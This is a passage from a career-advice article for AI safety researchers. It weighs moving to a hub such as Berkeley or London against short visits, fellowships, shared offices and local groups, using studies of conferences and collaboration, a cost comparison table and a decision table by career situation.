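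Two of the three also looked at what happened to the papers. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, by De Leon and McQuillin, estimates that presenting a paper at the conference raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points.

Smaller meetings give people more time together. *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (Chai and Freeman, 2019) studied 15 Gordon Research Conferences, where 80 to 150 scientists spend a week together at a remote site. It compared 1,254 people who attended biology conferences between 1992 and 1995 with similar scientists who didn't. Attending increased collaboration with other participants by 9.4% among people who had never worked with any of them, and by 19.5% among people who had. As in the hurricane study, total collaboration hardly changed.

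These percentages are less reliable than those from the hurricane. Scientists who want new collaborators are more likely to attend, so Chai and Freeman predicted attendance from each person's experience, research profile and distance from the venue. This method works only if those three things affect collaboration only through attendance. But among the people who attended, junior scientists formed 64% more collaborations with other participants than senior ones, and people who lived closer also formed more. When Chai and Freeman analysed all the scientists together, they found no significant effect on collaboration between participants.

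Repeated meetings seem to achieve more than a single one. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* finds that scientists who served together on grant review panels for the US National Institutes of Health cited each other more for up to ten years afterwards. The effect grew with the number of times they had met. Cheaper travel also helps. Collaborations between scientists rose by 50% after a low-cost airline began flying between their cities, according to a study summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Lower travel costs boost scientific collaboration* (2018). Good scientists with weak local colleagues benefited the most.

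None of these studies compared visiting with moving, and the three on meetings use data from before video calls became routine. Together, they suggest that visits are a good way to start collaborations between people in different places. They are much weaker evidence that visits can replace the daily feedback a beginner needs.

### Options between moving and staying

A residential fellowship, such as LASR Labs in London or Astra in Berkeley, is usually the best way for a beginner to try living at a hub, because it provides a stipend, a supervisor and a fixed end date. Fellows who plan to return home should arrange their next steps before they leave. They could ask their mentor for a monthly call, agree on a joint paper with another fellow and find out who would act as a reference.

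Shared offices make short visits more useful. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) has housed research organisations and training programmes since it opened in September 2023. According to LISA's *Membership overview*, people who mainly work elsewhere can become visiting members and use the communal areas, reserve desks and join its Slack. In Berkeley, FAR Labs has hosted independent researchers alongside its member organisations. Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, gives people from partner organisations such as MIRI and GovAI two free days a month and invites out-of-town AI safety researchers to get in touch. Visitors should confirm a desk and its price before booking a flight.

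A conference brings many people to one place, but they are often fully booked. Staying another week works better, because the researcher can then meet people who were too busy during the conference and follow up on the best conversations. A small meeting on the researcher's own subject is probably better than a large general one, since Campos and colleagues found that conferences mainly helped people who already worked on closely related topics.

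A local group is the cheapest option, though someone may have to start it. The founder of the Lisbon hub found that many people in Portugal were already interested and just needed somewhere to go. *AI Safety Hub Free Agency* proposes sending experienced organisers to other cities for three to six months to help a local person set up a hub. A commenter doubted that outsiders would have enough local knowledge, and preferred giving more support to people already starting groups. A group of beginners still needs advice from experienced people elsewhere, so it works best with visits to a hub.

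### What a year in Berkeley costs compared with visits

A researcher in Warsaw whose living costs are $2,000 a month could move to Berkeley or make two-week visits while still paying rent at home. Lighthaven, a Berkeley conference venue, lists an approximate price of $100 to $250 per person per day for retreats, conferences and lodging. It mostly hosts groups, but this is a reasonable range for a short stay nearby. The figures for the flight, food and local transport are assumptions.

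| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lodging for 14 nights | $1,400 | $3,500 |
| Return flight | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Food and local transport, at $60 a day | $840 | $840 |
| **One visit** | **$3,440** | **$5,540** |
| **Two visits** | **$6,880** | **$11,080** |
| **Three visits** | **$10,320** | **$16,620** |

Three visits cost as much as an extra $860 to $1,385 a month in living expenses for a year. Moving is therefore cheaper only if living in Berkeley costs less than about $2,860 to $3,385 a month, which is unlikely for someone who lives alone. MATS pays its fellows about $5,400 a month and still helps them with housing. If the researcher could live in Berkeley on $4,500 a month, moving would cost an extra $30,000 a year, roughly two to three times as much as three visits.

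But moving is cheaper per day. The researcher would pay about $82 extra per day for a full year in Berkeley, compared with $246 to $396 per day for 42 days as a visitor. The other 323 days may be good value for a beginner who needs daily feedback, but probably not for an experienced researcher who mainly wants to meet people and hear news.

This comparison assumes the researcher's income is the same in both places. A salary at a hub is often high enough to cover the extra cost, and a residential fellowship pays for it directly. In the comments on *Most EAs should probably not be living in high cost of...*, a former start-up manager argued that employers who value working in person should pay more to people who come to the office, as the start-up had. Visiting London from Warsaw is also much cheaper than visiting Berkeley.

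### How to decide

It makes sense to start with anything that could rule out moving. Someone who can't get a visa, has to care for a parent or has a partner who can't leave a job doesn't need to compare Berkeley and London, and can focus on remote work and, if they can travel, visits. *Location Discussion Takeaways* points out that among people who are free to move, some care most about low living costs and others about high salaries, and few places offer both.

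The choice also depends on the type of research. Someone who wants to study unreleased models should move if offered a job at a company that develops them, and a policy researcher may have to live near a particular government. Theorists and people who run small experiments on open-weight models have less reason to move.

When the research itself doesn't determine whether someone should move, visit or stay, career stage is the most important factor. Beginners should apply for residential fellowships as well as remote programmes. Experienced researchers can start with two visits a year and move only if that isn't enough.

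Anyone considering a permanent move without an offer should first spend a month living in the destination as a resident would. They should avoid conference weeks, rent an ordinary room, cook, commute and work full days. Keeping the lease at home or subletting the flat lets them return if they dislike the new place.

| Situation | What to try first | Signs after a year that it was the wrong choice |
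|---|---|---|
| Beginner who can leave home for a few months | Residential fellowship, then return or move depending on offers | After returning, they no longer hear from their mentor or the other fellows |
| Beginner who can't leave | Remote mentored programme, a local group and, if possible, one visit | No finished project, and no experienced researcher has criticised their work |
| Experienced researcher with their own research plan | Stay and make two or three visits | They keep learning too late that others have already tried their ideas |
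| Engineer who wants to study unreleased models | Move for a specific job | They rarely talk to people outside their team and could do the same work remotely |
| Mid-career professional with a family | Remote or hybrid job, or help to start a local organisation | Employers are interested until they mention where they live |
| Someone who has moved without an offer | Set a date and a savings limit for returning | They know few more researchers than they did after the first month |

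A single bad year can also be bad luck. Someone who hasn't found a job in Warsaw might not have found one in Berkeley either, because most applicants to selective programmes fail wherever they live. Before choosing, the researcher should write down the one or two things they expect their location to provide, such as a supervisor or three people who will read their drafts, and check after a year whether they got them. If they have the supervisor but no job, they may need a different project or more training rather than another city. If they never found a supervisor and everyone suitable works in London, a few months there would be sensible.
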